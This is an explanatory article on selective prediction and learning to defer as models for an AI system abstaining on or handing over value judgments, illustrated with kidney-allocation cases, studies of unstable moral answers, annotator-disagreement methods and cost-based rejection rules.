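# Learning to defer and selective prediction as models for abstaining on value judgments

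## What it means for a machine to decline or hand over a decision

In machine learning, a system abstains when it chooses not to give its own answer or take its own action on a case. Two lines of research address when a system should abstain. In selective prediction, a system answers only the cases on which it is confident enough. In learning to defer (L2D), developers train a system to choose, case by case, between its own answer and a human judge's, based on how good each is likely to be. Researchers developed both methods on questions with checkable answers, such as whether a tumour is malignant. Some researchers and commentators now propose a similar approach for value judgments, which are judgments about what is better, permissible or fair rather than about facts.

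### One kidney, two patients

Suppose one donor kidney is available and two patients could receive it. Patient A is 32, had two alcoholic drinks a day before falling ill, and has no dependents. Patient B is 55, does not drink, and has two dependents. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, put choices like this one to survey participants, and Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, put them to large language models (LLMs). Dickerson and colleagues note that such choices often have no single objectively correct answer.

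A system in charge of this case can do four things. It can decide, naming A or B. It can abstain and let a default apply, such as the order of the waiting list or no action. It can ask a clarifying question, such as whether Patient A still drinks, and then decide using the answer. Or it can hand the whole decision to a human judge. Inside an organisation, handing a decision to someone with more authority is called escalation.

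A machine gives no answer whether it abstains or hands over a decision, but the two differ in what happens next. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), a paper on systems that rank options, distinguishes learning to defer, where the fallback is usually a human expert whose performance the designers model explicitly, from plain abstention, which often means returning to a default or withholding an intervention. This matters a good deal for the two patients, because a default still allocates the kidney, or lets it go to waste, without anyone having judged the case.

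### Coverage, risk and the quality of the human judge

The simplest abstaining system is a classifier, a program that sorts cases into a fixed set of labels, with one extra output that means "no label". The older literature calls this output the reject option. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes such a system as a predictor, which produces an answer, combined with a rejector, which releases or withholds it.

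El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, give the two measures that most later work uses. Coverage is the share of cases the system decides itself. Selective risk is the error rate on those cases alone. Write f(x) for the system's answer to case x, and let g(x) be 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains. Coverage is then the average of g(X), and

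selective risk = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / E[g(X)],

where Y is the correct answer and the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

A model that decides 100 cases might get 20 wrong. If it answers only the 70 cases on which it is most confident, it might get 4 wrong. Its coverage is then 70%, and its selective risk falls from 20% to 4/70, or 5.7%. The model itself has not improved. Its other 16 errors were among the 30 cases it no longer answers, and somebody still has to deal with those cases.

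If human judges take the 30 cases and err on 3, the model and humans together make 7 errors. If the humans err on 12, the total is 16, not much better than letting the model decide everything. If they err on 16 of the 30, the handover gains nothing. Selective risk stays at 5.7% throughout, so it does not measure how well the model and humans perform together.

L2D also changes which cases go to the humans. Suppose 9 of the humans' 12 errors fall within a block of 10 cases, and the model would get only 5 of those 10 wrong. The better policy leaves the block with the model, which then decides 80 cases and gets 9 wrong. Its selective risk roughly doubles, to 11%, but the team's errors fall from 16 to 12. A developer who looked only at selective risk would reject this improvement.

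All of this depends on a usable measure of confidence. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 800 of a thousand answers given 80% confidence are correct. Picking out the 70 most confident cases requires only scores that rank the cases correctly, even if the scores are badly calibrated. For example, a system might give 99% confidence to answers that are right nine times in ten and 90% to answers that are right half the time. Those scores are far too high, but they still put the answers in the right order. Calibration becomes necessary when someone compares the score with an outside quantity, such as a penalty for abstaining or a human's chance of being right.

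### From the reject option to learning to defer

The reject option began in pattern recognition. Chow published on it in 1957, and *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derived an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between error and rejection rates. This early work assumed that the designer knows the underlying probabilities in full. In practice, the purpose was often to hand rejected cases to a person. For example, *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems* (Garris and Wilson, 1992) compared two reject mechanisms at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which planned for a human transcriber to resolve the characters that the machine rejected.

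El-Yaniv and Wiener dropped the assumption that the probabilities are known and asked what a system can guarantee from training examples alone. Their system considers every candidate rule that fits all the training examples, and answers a new case only if all these rules agree on it. One of the rules is assumed to be the true one, so a unanimous answer cannot be wrong. If the set of candidates is finite, the share of cases the system refuses is guaranteed to stay within a limit that shrinks in proportion to one over the number of training examples. There may be no useful guarantee for an infinite set. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a situation in which any system that separates cases with straight lines or planes must refuse every case to guarantee zero errors.

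Earlier methods charged a constant penalty for every rejection and did not model the person who receives the rejected cases. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) added that person in *Predict Responsibly* and coined the term "learning to defer". They replaced the constant penalty with the human's expected loss on each input, and proved that the older approach is the special case in which that loss never varies. Their example is a model that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising the non-pigmented form. The older approach would pass all such cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should answer despite its low confidence.

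Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, define the ideal policy as handing over a decision exactly when the model's best answer is no more likely to be right than the expert's. They also give a training method that provably aims at this policy. More recent work, such as Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), covers choosing among several experts, human or machine, each with a cost. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) treats the value of abstention as well established and describes a field now focused on how best to abstain. It also criticizes theoretical work for neglecting how users respond to an adviser that sometimes abstains.

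### Three kinds of doubt

A system may have grounds to abstain for quite different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

Some doubt would go away with more data. A patient may have a rare condition that is missing from the training records, so the model has to extrapolate. Enough records of similar patients would establish how they tend to fare. Hendrickx and colleagues call abstention on such cases novelty rejection, and Schuster (2024) calls it outlier abstention in *Abstaining Machine Learning*, a philosophical study of these systems.

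Other doubt comes from chance in the case itself. Two patients with the same profile receive equally good kidneys, and one graft lasts fifteen years while the other fails within months. A thousand more records would only make the estimate of the odds more exact. Hendrickx and colleagues place this under ambiguity rejection, along with cases in which the model is too simple for the pattern it has to learn. They add that what looks like chance may be the effect of a relevant feature missing from the data. If so, a new measurement of the patient would help, though data on more patients would not, and asking a clarifying question is one way to get it.

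Doubt about which value should prevail can remain even when the facts are known. Suppose everyone knows exactly how many years of life each patient would gain. It is still an open question whether Patient B's dependents should count, and whether Patient A's drinking should. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) follows the philosopher William MacAskill and colleagues in defining moral uncertainty as uncertainty about moral or evaluative matters rather than descriptive ones, and observes that the choice between moral theories may stay open after every descriptive problem is solved. Value abstention means abstaining because the right value judgment is in doubt, even if the facts are clear. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that such uncertainty is the rational response to the disagreement we observe among people and among theories. It extends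 the point beyond morality, since legal reasons and reasons of politeness also bear on what a system should do, and there is no agreed way to weigh all these reasons together.

In training data, doubt about values can look the same as chance. If 60 out of 100 people give the kidney to Patient A, a classifier trained on their answers will produce the same confidence score as one trained on the results of a treatment that works 60% of the time. But unlike the success rate, which measures how well the treatment works, the vote only measures what people chose and doesn't show whether the majority is right. If the developers keep only the majority answer for each case, the label is always A and the data no longer contain any sign of doubt.

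Even within value questions, a system may need to detect more than one kind of difficulty. In *Human in the Loop!*, the philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes uncertainty from hard choices, in which the options are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par". On her account, a coin toss is permissible under uncertainty, as far as the options themselves go, but never in a hard choice. This position is contested. McElfresh and colleagues report that many philosophers accept a coin toss as a reasonable response to indecision, and their own participants often chose one even between patients whose claims were not equal. The dispute matters in practice because a system that may toss a coin does not need to involve a human.

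### Why the pattern appeals for value judgments

Deferral is attractive because a machine could handle most routine cases while people keep control of the contested ones. In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security technologist Schneier (2025) imagines such an arrangement, in which humans work out the rules, machines implement them, and the hard cases come back to humans. Chang wants designers to build machines that recognise hard choices, as a new way of putting a human in the loop. Another reason to defer, from Dickerson and colleagues, is that LLMs tend to give one firm answer on questions that divide people. This hides reasonable disagreement and gives the chosen option an authority it may not deserve.

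One objection to deferral is that the machine may fail to notice the cases it ought to hand over. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents built to optimise several objectives at once are structurally unable to identify incommensurable options, meaning options that no common scale can rank. If Wang is right, such an agent would keep deciding with full confidence in the very cases people most want to decide themselves. Wang also doubts that a human in the loop is enough in many settings where such agents work.

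Even if the machine can spot the cases it should decline or hand over, the methods from factual tasks still rely on four assumptions: that a correct answer exists, that the human is closer to it than the machine is, that human skill is stable, and that human time is available.

All the work described above depends on having a correct answer. El-Yaniv and Wiener assume a true rule that labels each case without error. Madras and colleagues, and Mozannar and Sontag, count the machine's mistakes and the human's against a known label. Without such a label, "4 errors in 70" has no meaning. A developer can use a substitute, such as the majority view or a committee's verdict, but selective risk then measures disagreement with that substitute.

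L2D scores the human against the label rather than assuming the human is closer to the truth, as the melanoma example shows. This again raises the problem of where the label comes from. The standard objective also leaves out accountability as a reason for handover. People may want a doctor or an elected body to make a decision because the doctor or body is accountable for it, whether or not their judgment is more accurate.

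Madras and colleagues treat the human judge as a fixed function that the system cannot influence. They tested a simulated inconsistent judge by adding noise to its answers for some groups of people, but that noise does not drift over time. Real people show response instability, meaning that the same person sometimes answers the same moral question differently on different days. If a radiologist reads the same X-ray twice and gives different answers, at least one reading was wrong, but someone who changes their mind about the kidney may have thought about it more.

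Finally, people must be available to decide the cases a machine hands over. Hendrickx and colleagues list as one benefit of the reject option that people need to decide only a small number of cases. Mozannar and Sontag allow a penalty for each query to the expert, which may vary with the case but not with how many others are already waiting. Their formulation leaves out review capacity, the number of cases or hours of work that human judges can handle in a period. At 70% coverage, a service that receives 10,000 cases a day sends 3,000 of them to people. At five minutes each, that is 250 hours of work, or a full day's work for about thirty people.

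## Choosing a standard when human judges disagree and change their minds

Training or scoring a deferral policy requires labels against which to score the model and the human judge. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) are unusually open about this dependence in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*. They study systems that receive cases one at a time, and they allow the cases, the available experts and the experts' reliability to vary, but they keep the process that generates the correct label for each case fixed. They argue that deferral would make no sense without this fixed process, since an expert's reliability "can only be assessed relative to a consistent source of truth".

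Nobody has such a source for the two patients and the kidney, so the developer has to pick a substitute, and that choice determines what the system learns.

### Candidate labels for a value question

For a decision that concerns one patient, such as whether to accept an imperfect kidney now or wait for a better one, the natural label is the patient's own verdict. A system trained on such labels learns to predict what individuals want, so its errors are mistakes about a person's wishes. Deferring to that person is always right, because their verdict defines the right answer. But this standard gives no label when interests conflict, as with Patients A and B, who would presumably each ask for the kidney.

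A majority vote gives a label for almost any case, and the system then learns the views of the largest group. Machine learning developers commonly pay several people to label each example and keep the most frequent answer. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) reports that as many as a third of expert annotators disagree on an average example in tasks such as spotting toxic comments or misinformation. It also cites a toxicity task in which a classifier scores 0.95 by the usual method, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Changing only the standard, so that it takes proper account of people outside the majority, lowers the same classifier's score to 0.73.

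A panel costs less than a survey of the population, and its members can hear one another's reasons. But the system learns the outlook of whoever sat on the panel, which may not resemble anyone else's.

If the label is the verdict of an expert, such as a transplant physician or a hospital ethicist, the system learns to imitate that expert, quirks included. If the same expert later decides the cases the system hands over, the standard is circular, because the expert never errs when measured against their own labels. Under Mozannar and Sontag's rule, the system should then hand over every case in which it is not certain how the expert would answer, unless each handover carries a penalty.

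Finally, the label could be the verdict a person would reach with the relevant facts and time to think. This may be the closest to the person's real view, but no dataset contains it. A developer can only ask the person again later and hope that the later answer is more considered.

### The same question on different days

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) studied how people answer the same moral question when asked it repeatedly. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in up to five sessions of 60 choices each, held up to three days apart. Each patient had eight listed features, including dependents, expected years of life gained, drinking, past violent crimes and time on the waiting list. Six cases appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the position of the patients shuffled so that people would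 not recognise the repeats. The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks. Of those 404, 132 completed all five.

For each repeated case, the researchers identified the patient a participant chose more often and calculated the share of answers that matched this choice. Someone who picks Patient A eight times out of ten has a stability of 80% and a response instability of 20%. Average instability ranged from about 6% to 20% across cases. It was lowest where seven of the eight features favoured one patient and the eighth favoured the other, and significantly higher where the considerations were evenly matched. In one evenly matched case, Patient A did not drink and had no criminal record, but was obese and had no dependents. Patient B had a normal weight and three dependents, but had one drink a day and two serious convictions.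 The patients were equal in all other respects.

People who took longer over a case tended to make slightly less stable judgments, so haste does not seem to explain the changes. Judgments also tended to be slightly less stable among people who weighed more features and people whose other answers suggested that the case was a close call for them.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session to see whether the way people decided changed too. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). They then split the participants at the median on both measures and classed 147 people as stable in both their answers and their fitted models, and 153 as unstable in both.

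Unstable participants' answers were harder to predict. A neural network trained on a single participant's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher, on average, for people who were unstable in both respects than for people who were stable in both. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2, a language model, fine-tuned on everyone's pooled answers, but it predicted every group less accurately than the network did. The network's errors for unstable participants also grew with the number of questions since training, in three of the four sessions used for training.

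In a factual task, a developer would treat changes in a judge's answers as noise and average them away. Keswani and colleagues argue that some of these changes may be legitimate moral change, which a system should follow, but that it should ignore changes caused by tiredness or wandering attention. The two kinds are hard to tell apart in their data. The participants with the steadiest answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Their recorded choices are consistent with growing tired and taking a shortcut, which would make the early answers better labels, but also with working out what mattered to them, which would make the later answers better.

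The researchers therefore want future studies to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. But stated reasons can be inaccurate too. In the same study, participants with steady answers tended to rate features as important even when those features had little influence on their choices.

The study lasted only about eight days for those who finished, and it put hypothetical cases to members of the public, who may decide differently from doctors. Two thirds of the people who passed the attention checks did not complete three sessions, and those who did may not be typical.

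*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) had earlier put kidney cases to far fewer people over more sessions. It analysed 19 people in one experiment and 52 in another, with up to ten sessions in two weeks. In the larger experiment, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on cases where nearly everyone agreed, and 86–88% of the time on the three controversial cases. All but 5 of the 52 changed their answer to at least one repeated case. People were least consistent when their other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims. Boerstler and colleagues point out that some of these people may have been indifferent. Someone who thinks two patients are equally deserving can pick a different one each time without changing their view.

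They also compared people with themselves and with each other. Models fitted to two sessions of the same person made the same choice for about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, and models fitted to two different people did so for about 74%. The comparison probably understates self-agreement, because each same-person model learned from a single session, while the models of different people learned from all of each person's sessions and so had less error. When the researchers simulated a judge who always followed a fixed rule, models fitted to that judge's single sessions agreed with each other only 88% of the time.

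Inconsistent answers limit how well any human judge can score. Suppose a judge gives one answer to a hard yes-or-no case 86% of the time and the other answer 14% of the time, and each answer is independent of the last. Two of the judge's answers will agree with probability 0.86² + 0.14², or about 76%. A developer who used one answer as the label and scored the other against it would record an error rate of about 24%, even though the judge's leaning never changed.

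### When the outcome depends on who is on duty

People also differ from one another, and handover turns those differences into different outcomes. Suppose 60% of the population would give the kidney to Patient A and 40% to Patient B, and the case goes to one judge drawn at random. The judge gives the majority verdict 60% of the time. A panel of three, voting independently, gives it if all three members favour A or if exactly two do:

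0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 64.8%.

Tripling the number of judges adds less than five percentage points. With a 90/10 split, the same panel gives the majority verdict 97.2% of the time. The table below also shows how often two identical cases would get different verdicts if different judges were on duty.

| Split in the population | One judge gives the majority verdict | Panel of three gives it | Two single judges reach different verdicts | Two panels reach different verdicts |
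|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 60% | 64.8% | 48% | 45.6% |
| 75/25 | 75% | 84.4% | 37.5% | 26.4% |
| 90/10 | 90% | 97.2% | 18% | 5.4% |

Panels make outcomes nearly uniform when people already largely agree, but hardly help when people are divided. If people split 60/40, a panel would need about 65 members to match the population's majority verdict 95% of the time. The split was even closer in one of Boerstler and colleagues' controversial cases, where Patient A received 52.9% of the choices. Three answers drawn at random from these would produce a majority for A about 54% of the time.

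The same arithmetic is more encouraging for factual questions, where it underlies Condorcet's jury theorem. If each judge independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority vote of a larger panel is more likely to be correct. On a value question, the 60% is the share of people who hold a view, so enlarging the panel only makes its vote more likely to match the majority opinion. If panel members discuss the case before voting, their votes are no longer independent, and the panel may do better or worse than these figures.

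### Keeping the disagreement in the data

A developer may prefer not to reduce conflicting judgments to a single label. *Data annotations as pedagogical hints* (Raumanns, Elstner and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in machine learning from treating disagreement between annotators as noise to treating it as information. It cites a distinction between prescriptive annotation, which assumes one correct label, and descriptive annotation, which allows several valid readings. It also cites carelessness, ambiguity and missing information as causes of disagreement, so a developer who keeps every dissenting label will keep some mistakes too.

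The simplest method is to train on the distribution of labels, so that the model learns to output "60% would choose A" instead of "A". A deferral policy can then, for example, hand over every case with a close split. But as Gordon and colleagues note, a distribution does not show who disagrees or why. Sixty firm supporters of A and forty of B produce the same distribution as a hundred people who each lean 60/40 toward A and answer differently from day to day. The outcome depends on which judge gets the case in the first group, and on when the judge is asked in the second. A developer can only tell the two apart by asking the same people again.

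Annotator-specific models use information about who gave each label. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues, 2023) compares three designs. One predicts only the aggregated label. Another has a separate output layer for each annotator on top of shared text-processing layers. The third, the paper's own design, learns a numerical profile for each annotator and adds it to the representation of the text, so all annotators can share one output layer.

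Mokhberian and colleagues tested the models on 9,814 tweets, each judged five times for offensiveness. The aggregate model predicted individual annotators' answers with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100) of 66.8, compared with 61.9 for the model with separate layers and 69.7 for the one with annotator profiles. They think the model with separate layers did worse because some annotators had labelled too few tweets to train their own layer. A service that gives each judge only a few value questions would face the same problem.

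The models were worse at predicting which items people would disagree about. Across three datasets, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement ranged from 0.14 to 0.54. A system that used such predictions to choose which cases to hand over would miss many contested ones.

Jury learning, a method from Gordon and colleagues, simulates a vote by predicting individuals' ratings. A developer specifies the jury's make-up, for example six men and six women with a given ethnic mix. The system repeatedly draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts how each would rate a new comment, and combines the results. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision, which gives a rough idea of how contested the case is.

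Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries for judging toxic comments. Non-white jurors' share of these juries was 2.9 times the share implicit in a large existing dataset, and using the juries changed 14% of the classifications. Their model predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a conventional model.

This improves on a majority vote adopted by default, because the developer has to state whose views count. But that choice is itself a value judgment. Gordon and colleagues suggest giving women and Black jurors a central place in judging online toxicity, since they are frequent targets. The right members of a kidney jury are less obvious, because patients, doctors and donors' families all have a claim. The system also extrapolates from ratings the jurors gave to other comments, without their ever having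 considered the case in hand. If those ratings were unstable, the simulated verdict will reflect that instability.

### When a difference in values looks like a difference in skill

L2D methods for several experts also track individuals, but they grade each one against a common label. In *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022), the system has one score for each possible label and one for each expert, and it converts the scores into shares p that add up to 1. For a case with correct label y, on which expert j answered m_j, the training loss is

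−log p(y) − Σ_j 1[m_j = y] · log p(defer to j),

where 1[m_j = y] is 1 if the expert's answer matches the label and 0 if it does not. Training therefore raises an expert's share on the kinds of case where that expert tends to match the label. An expert who differs from the label gets no credit, whatever the reason for the difference.

This makes sense for X-rays. For the kidney, suppose one judge gives priority to patients with dependents and another to years of life gained, and the labels come from a majority that favours years of life. Whenever the two considerations conflict, only the second judge matches the label, so the system learns to send all such cases to that judge. The first judge appears less competent, and the minority view no longer influences the cases where it could have changed the decision.

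Dang and colleagues' system receives feedback after each handover on whether the expert was correct. In medicine, a later test result might provide that feedback. On a value question, someone would have to consult the chosen standard again. Their method also allows an expert's reliability to change over time, for instance when clinicians tire. If a judge changed their mind about whether drinking should count, such a system would treat this as a change in the judge's accuracy.

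With some standards, the accuracy argument for handover disappears altogether. Suppose a share p of the population, more than half, would choose A, and the label is the answer of one person drawn at random. A model that knows the split answers A and matches the label with probability p. A human judge drawn from the same population matches it only when two random people agree, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². The model's lead is

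p − p² − (1 − p)² = (1 − p)(2p − 1),

which is positive for every split short of unanimity. At 60/40, the model scores 60% and the human 52%. If the label is the majority verdict, the model scores 100% and the human 60%.

Under Mozannar and Sontag's rule, such a model would keep the contested cases, whereas most advocates of handover want it to pass them to a person. Involving a person improves accuracy only if the model cannot predict how people would answer, or if that person judges better than people in general.

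### Are some people better moral judges?

Philosophers have long argued over moral deference, which means adopting a moral view because somebody else holds it. David Enoch defends it in *Moral Deference*, arguing that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, and so are sometimes obliged to follow a better judge. His example is a person who tends to support each new war at first and regret it weeks later, and whose colleague opposes these wars from the start. When the person has to vote on funding the next war, Enoch thinks they should follow the colleague. Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, finds this reasoning compelling and says that refusing to defer to someone better placed can be reckless.

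Enoch's argument also applies to a machine with a known blind spot. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) recounts an example from the philosopher Karen Jones about Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising the less blatant kinds. Jones holds that Peter should have been willing to take women's word for it. Similarly, a moderation system that misses veiled harassment could hand such cases to people who have experienced it. Enoch's argument supports this because there is evidence of what the system gets wrong and who does better. It gives no reason to hand over the 60/40 kidney case, where nobody has shown that the next judge on duty is better placed than the model.

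One objection to deference is that nobody can identify the better judges. A forecaster's record can be checked against the weather, but checking a moral adviser seems to require the knowledge that the person seeking advice lacks. Even in Enoch's example, the colleague's record is measured by how often she agreed with the person's own later opinion. Hills replies that the adviser doesn't always have to be right, but only needs the right experience and good judgement on the question at hand.

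*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority agree with Hills that moral expertise exists, though they differ on what it consists of. Believing that some people judge better than others is little help to a developer, because L2D requires an estimate of each judge's error rate on each kind of case.

*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a different explanation, that moral deference seems suspicious because it resembles deferring to a peer, someone no better placed to judge than oneself. This fits the randomly chosen kidney judge well, since the judge is a peer of all the people whose answers trained the model and has no special claim to overrule them.

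Another objection is that people who defer give up moral understanding. Hills argues that a person who understands why something is right can explain it, follow someone else's explanation, and draw the right conclusion in a similar case. Being told only the verdict does not give someone these abilities. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody told him to acts rightly, but his action lacks moral worth. Hills accepts that people with poor judgement may still do better to take someone's word. Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, likewise accepts that deferring may almost always be right when finding out for oneself is burdensome, but maintains that it would still have been better to reach the knowledge without deferring.

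This objection has little force against a machine that defers to a person, unless the machine has a moral character to protect. It is a stronger objection to letting the machine decide, because the hospital staff who act on its verdict are then deferring to it. If the machine hands the case over, a person at least has the chance to reason about it. Hills's account also shows what a system misses when it trains only on verdicts. The label "A" does not indicate whether the judge would still choose Patient A if Patient B had four dependents instead of two.

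Knutzen defends a presumption against moral deference that other reasons can outweigh, a position between the two camps. On this view, accepting a moral claim on trust matters less than holding it for years without examining it. Knutzen also holds that deference is called for only when a decision is urgent, since otherwise one can suspend judgment and think. A donor kidney must be transplanted quickly, so a hospital may have good reason to accept a verdict on trust. But a deferral policy sends the same kinds of question to people year after year. If Knutzen's point extends from individuals to institutions, a hospital that collected thousands of these verdicts without examining the reasons behind them would have a problem, even if each deferral was justified at the time.

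If a hospital hands cases to a transplant committee because the committee is accountable for them, the developer can check whether the committee decides similar cases similarly when its members change, and whether it gives reasons that a patient could challenge. These checks are more useful than an error rate for the committee, which the developer does not need.

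## Setting the price of abstaining

Abstaining lets a system avoid some mistakes, but a system that always abstains is useless. How often it should abstain depends on how bad an abstention is compared with an error. A delivery company can calculate how much a misread postcode costs and how much an abstention costs. For a value question, how bad each one is depends on moral views, and people may disagree about that as much as they disagree about the case.

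### Chow's rule

Chow's rule of 1970 compares two expected costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and an abstention costs c. If the system has probability p of being right, answering costs 1 − p on average, while abstaining costs c whatever the truth is. Answering is cheaper when 1 − p is less than c, in other words when

p > 1 − c.

If the penalty for abstaining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the system should answer when it is more than 80% confident. A test that deducts marks for wrong answers sets a threshold in the same way.

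*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets c, the penalty for abstaining, vary from case to case, although Hendrickx and colleagues report that most researchers assume it is constant. The rule also works when some errors are worse than others. As Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) state it in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the system picks the answer with the lowest expected loss and abstains if that loss is greater than c.

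On a yes-or-no question, the penalty for abstaining, c, must be below 0.5 for abstention to make sense, because guessing at random incurs an average penalty of 0.5. The rule also needs correct probabilities, and Hendrickx and colleagues warn that it is no longer appropriate when these are estimated from data. They prefer a method that derives the threshold from the penalties and the system's observed error rates. On a value question, those error rates, and therefore the threshold, depend on the standard of correctness the developer chooses.

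### A human who also makes mistakes

A flat charge for abstaining ignores who receives the case. Suppose an error costs S, whoever makes it, and handing a case over costs h in staff time and delay. Write e_m for the model's chance of error and e_h for the human's. Leaving aside what a clarifying question might be worth, the system should defer when

e_m × S > e_h × S + h.

Suppose a model errs 15% of the time, a human errs 10% of the time, and handing a case to the human adds a loss of 2. If an error carries a loss of 100, the expected loss is 15 for the model and 10 + 2 = 12 for the human, so the system should defer. If an error carries a loss of 20, the expected loss is 3 for the model and 2 + 2 = 4 for the human, so the system should act. The two options break even when an error carries a loss of 40.

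Dividing by S turns this back into Chow's rule, with c = e_h + h/S. As the stakes rise, the handover term h/S shrinks and c falls towards the human's error rate, not towards zero. A model that is less likely to err than the human should therefore keep the decision, however high the stakes.

Higher stakes never justify handover to a judge who is no better than the machine. If the human errs 20% of the time, the expected loss at stakes of 100 is 15 for the machine and 22 for handover. At stakes of 1,000, it is 150 and 202. This conflicts with the common intuition that people should make the gravest decisions. In the 60/40 kidney case, a model that knows the split matches the majority verdict more often than a randomly chosen judge does, so raising the stakes strengthens the case for leaving the decision with the model.

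Anyone who rejects that conclusion needs evidence that the human judges better, or a reason other than accuracy for handing the decision over. A developer could count accountability as a benefit of having a human decide, one that grows with the stakes. The size of that benefit, which can't be estimated from error rates, would then determine whether to defer in most cases.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

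Suppose a hospital uses a system to screen offers from living kidney donors. A woman offers her brother a kidney after their parents tell her they expect her to. Nobody disputes what the parents said, but it is unclear whether accepting a kidney given under that much pressure would be wrong.

Let q be the probability that accepting is wrong. Wrongly accepting incurs a loss of 50, wrongly refusing a loss of 5 and deferring a loss of 2. The expected loss is then 50q for accepting and 5(1 − q) for refusing.

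| q | Accept | Refuse | Defer | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 2 | Accept |
| 0.10 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 2 | Defer |
| 0.50 | 25.0 | 2.5 | 2 | Defer |
| 0.70 | 35.0 | 1.5 | 2 | Refuse |

Accepting beats deferring when 50q < 2, or q < 0.04. Refusing beats deferring when 5(1 − q) < 2, or q > 0.6. Between these values the system should defer. Accepting therefore requires more than 96% confidence, while refusing requires only more than 60%.

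If the cost of deferring is set too high, deferring is never the best choice. Accepting and refusing have the same expected cost, about 4.55, when q is 1/11, or about 0.09. At any other q, one of them has a lower expected cost, so a deferral cost above 4.55 rules out deferring at every q. In general, for two error costs a and b, the highest deferral cost at which deferring can still be a best choice is ab/(a + b), which gives Chow's limit of 0.5 when both errors cost 1.

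The flat cost of 2 assumes that the person who receives the case makes no mistakes. If that person accepts one in ten of the donations that should be refused, and refuses one in ten of those that should go ahead, the expected cost of deferring is 2 + 5q + 0.5(1 − q). The system should then defer only when q is between about 0.055 and 0.26, rather than between 0.04 and 0.60.

All these thresholds depend on the figures 50 and 5. If the penalty for wrongly accepting were 500, the system could accept only when q was below 0.004. *MOBA* (2019), a paper on abstention with two unequal kinds of error, lists the need to know the penalties in advance as a shortcoming of earlier models.

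### Why moral costs are hard to state

Franc and colleagues point out that the cost of abstaining is hard to define when it is measured in different physical units from the cost of an error, for example when abstaining takes minutes of a doctor's time and errors cause graft failures. Rival moral views may lack a common unit even for a single outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of someone who can save five people by killing one, and who thinks utilitarianism and an absolute ban on killing innocent people are equally likely to be right. The best choice depends on whether four extra deaths are worse on the first view than breaking the ban is on the second, and neither view provides a way to compare the two.

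The meaning of q is also unsettled. *Accounting for Context* (2026), a paper on aligning AI agents with several moral theories, treats the credence in a theory as a proxy for the share of people in a group who favour it. On that reading, a q of 0.3 would mean that 30% of the group thinks accepting the kidney is wrong, and the sums would give the result of a weighted vote rather than the option least likely to be wrong.

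Wrongly accepting the kidney would mostly harm the woman, while wrongly refusing it would mostly harm her brother. A cost of 5 for wrongly refusing is far too low if he dies on the waiting list. Adding up the costs also hides who is harmed. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes a principle from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson that takes this into account: exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A policy could have the lowest total cost and still fail this condition, for instance if its errors mainly harmed patients who rarely benefited from it.

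Some harms cannot be undone, so later successes do not make up for them. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) models a system that can gain at most 1 by acting on a case but can lose any amount, while abstaining always gains 0. Liaw and Plaut prove that a system which always acts on its first case, however unfamiliar, can face an infinite expected loss. But a cautious system may never find out when acting is safe, because abstaining does not show it what would have happened. If every case is far from what the system knows, no method can guarantee that its average shortfall will shrink to zero.

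Waiting also does harm, since the brother may become too ill for surgery before a committee can meet. The handover cost h therefore differs between patients and rises with the length of the queue.

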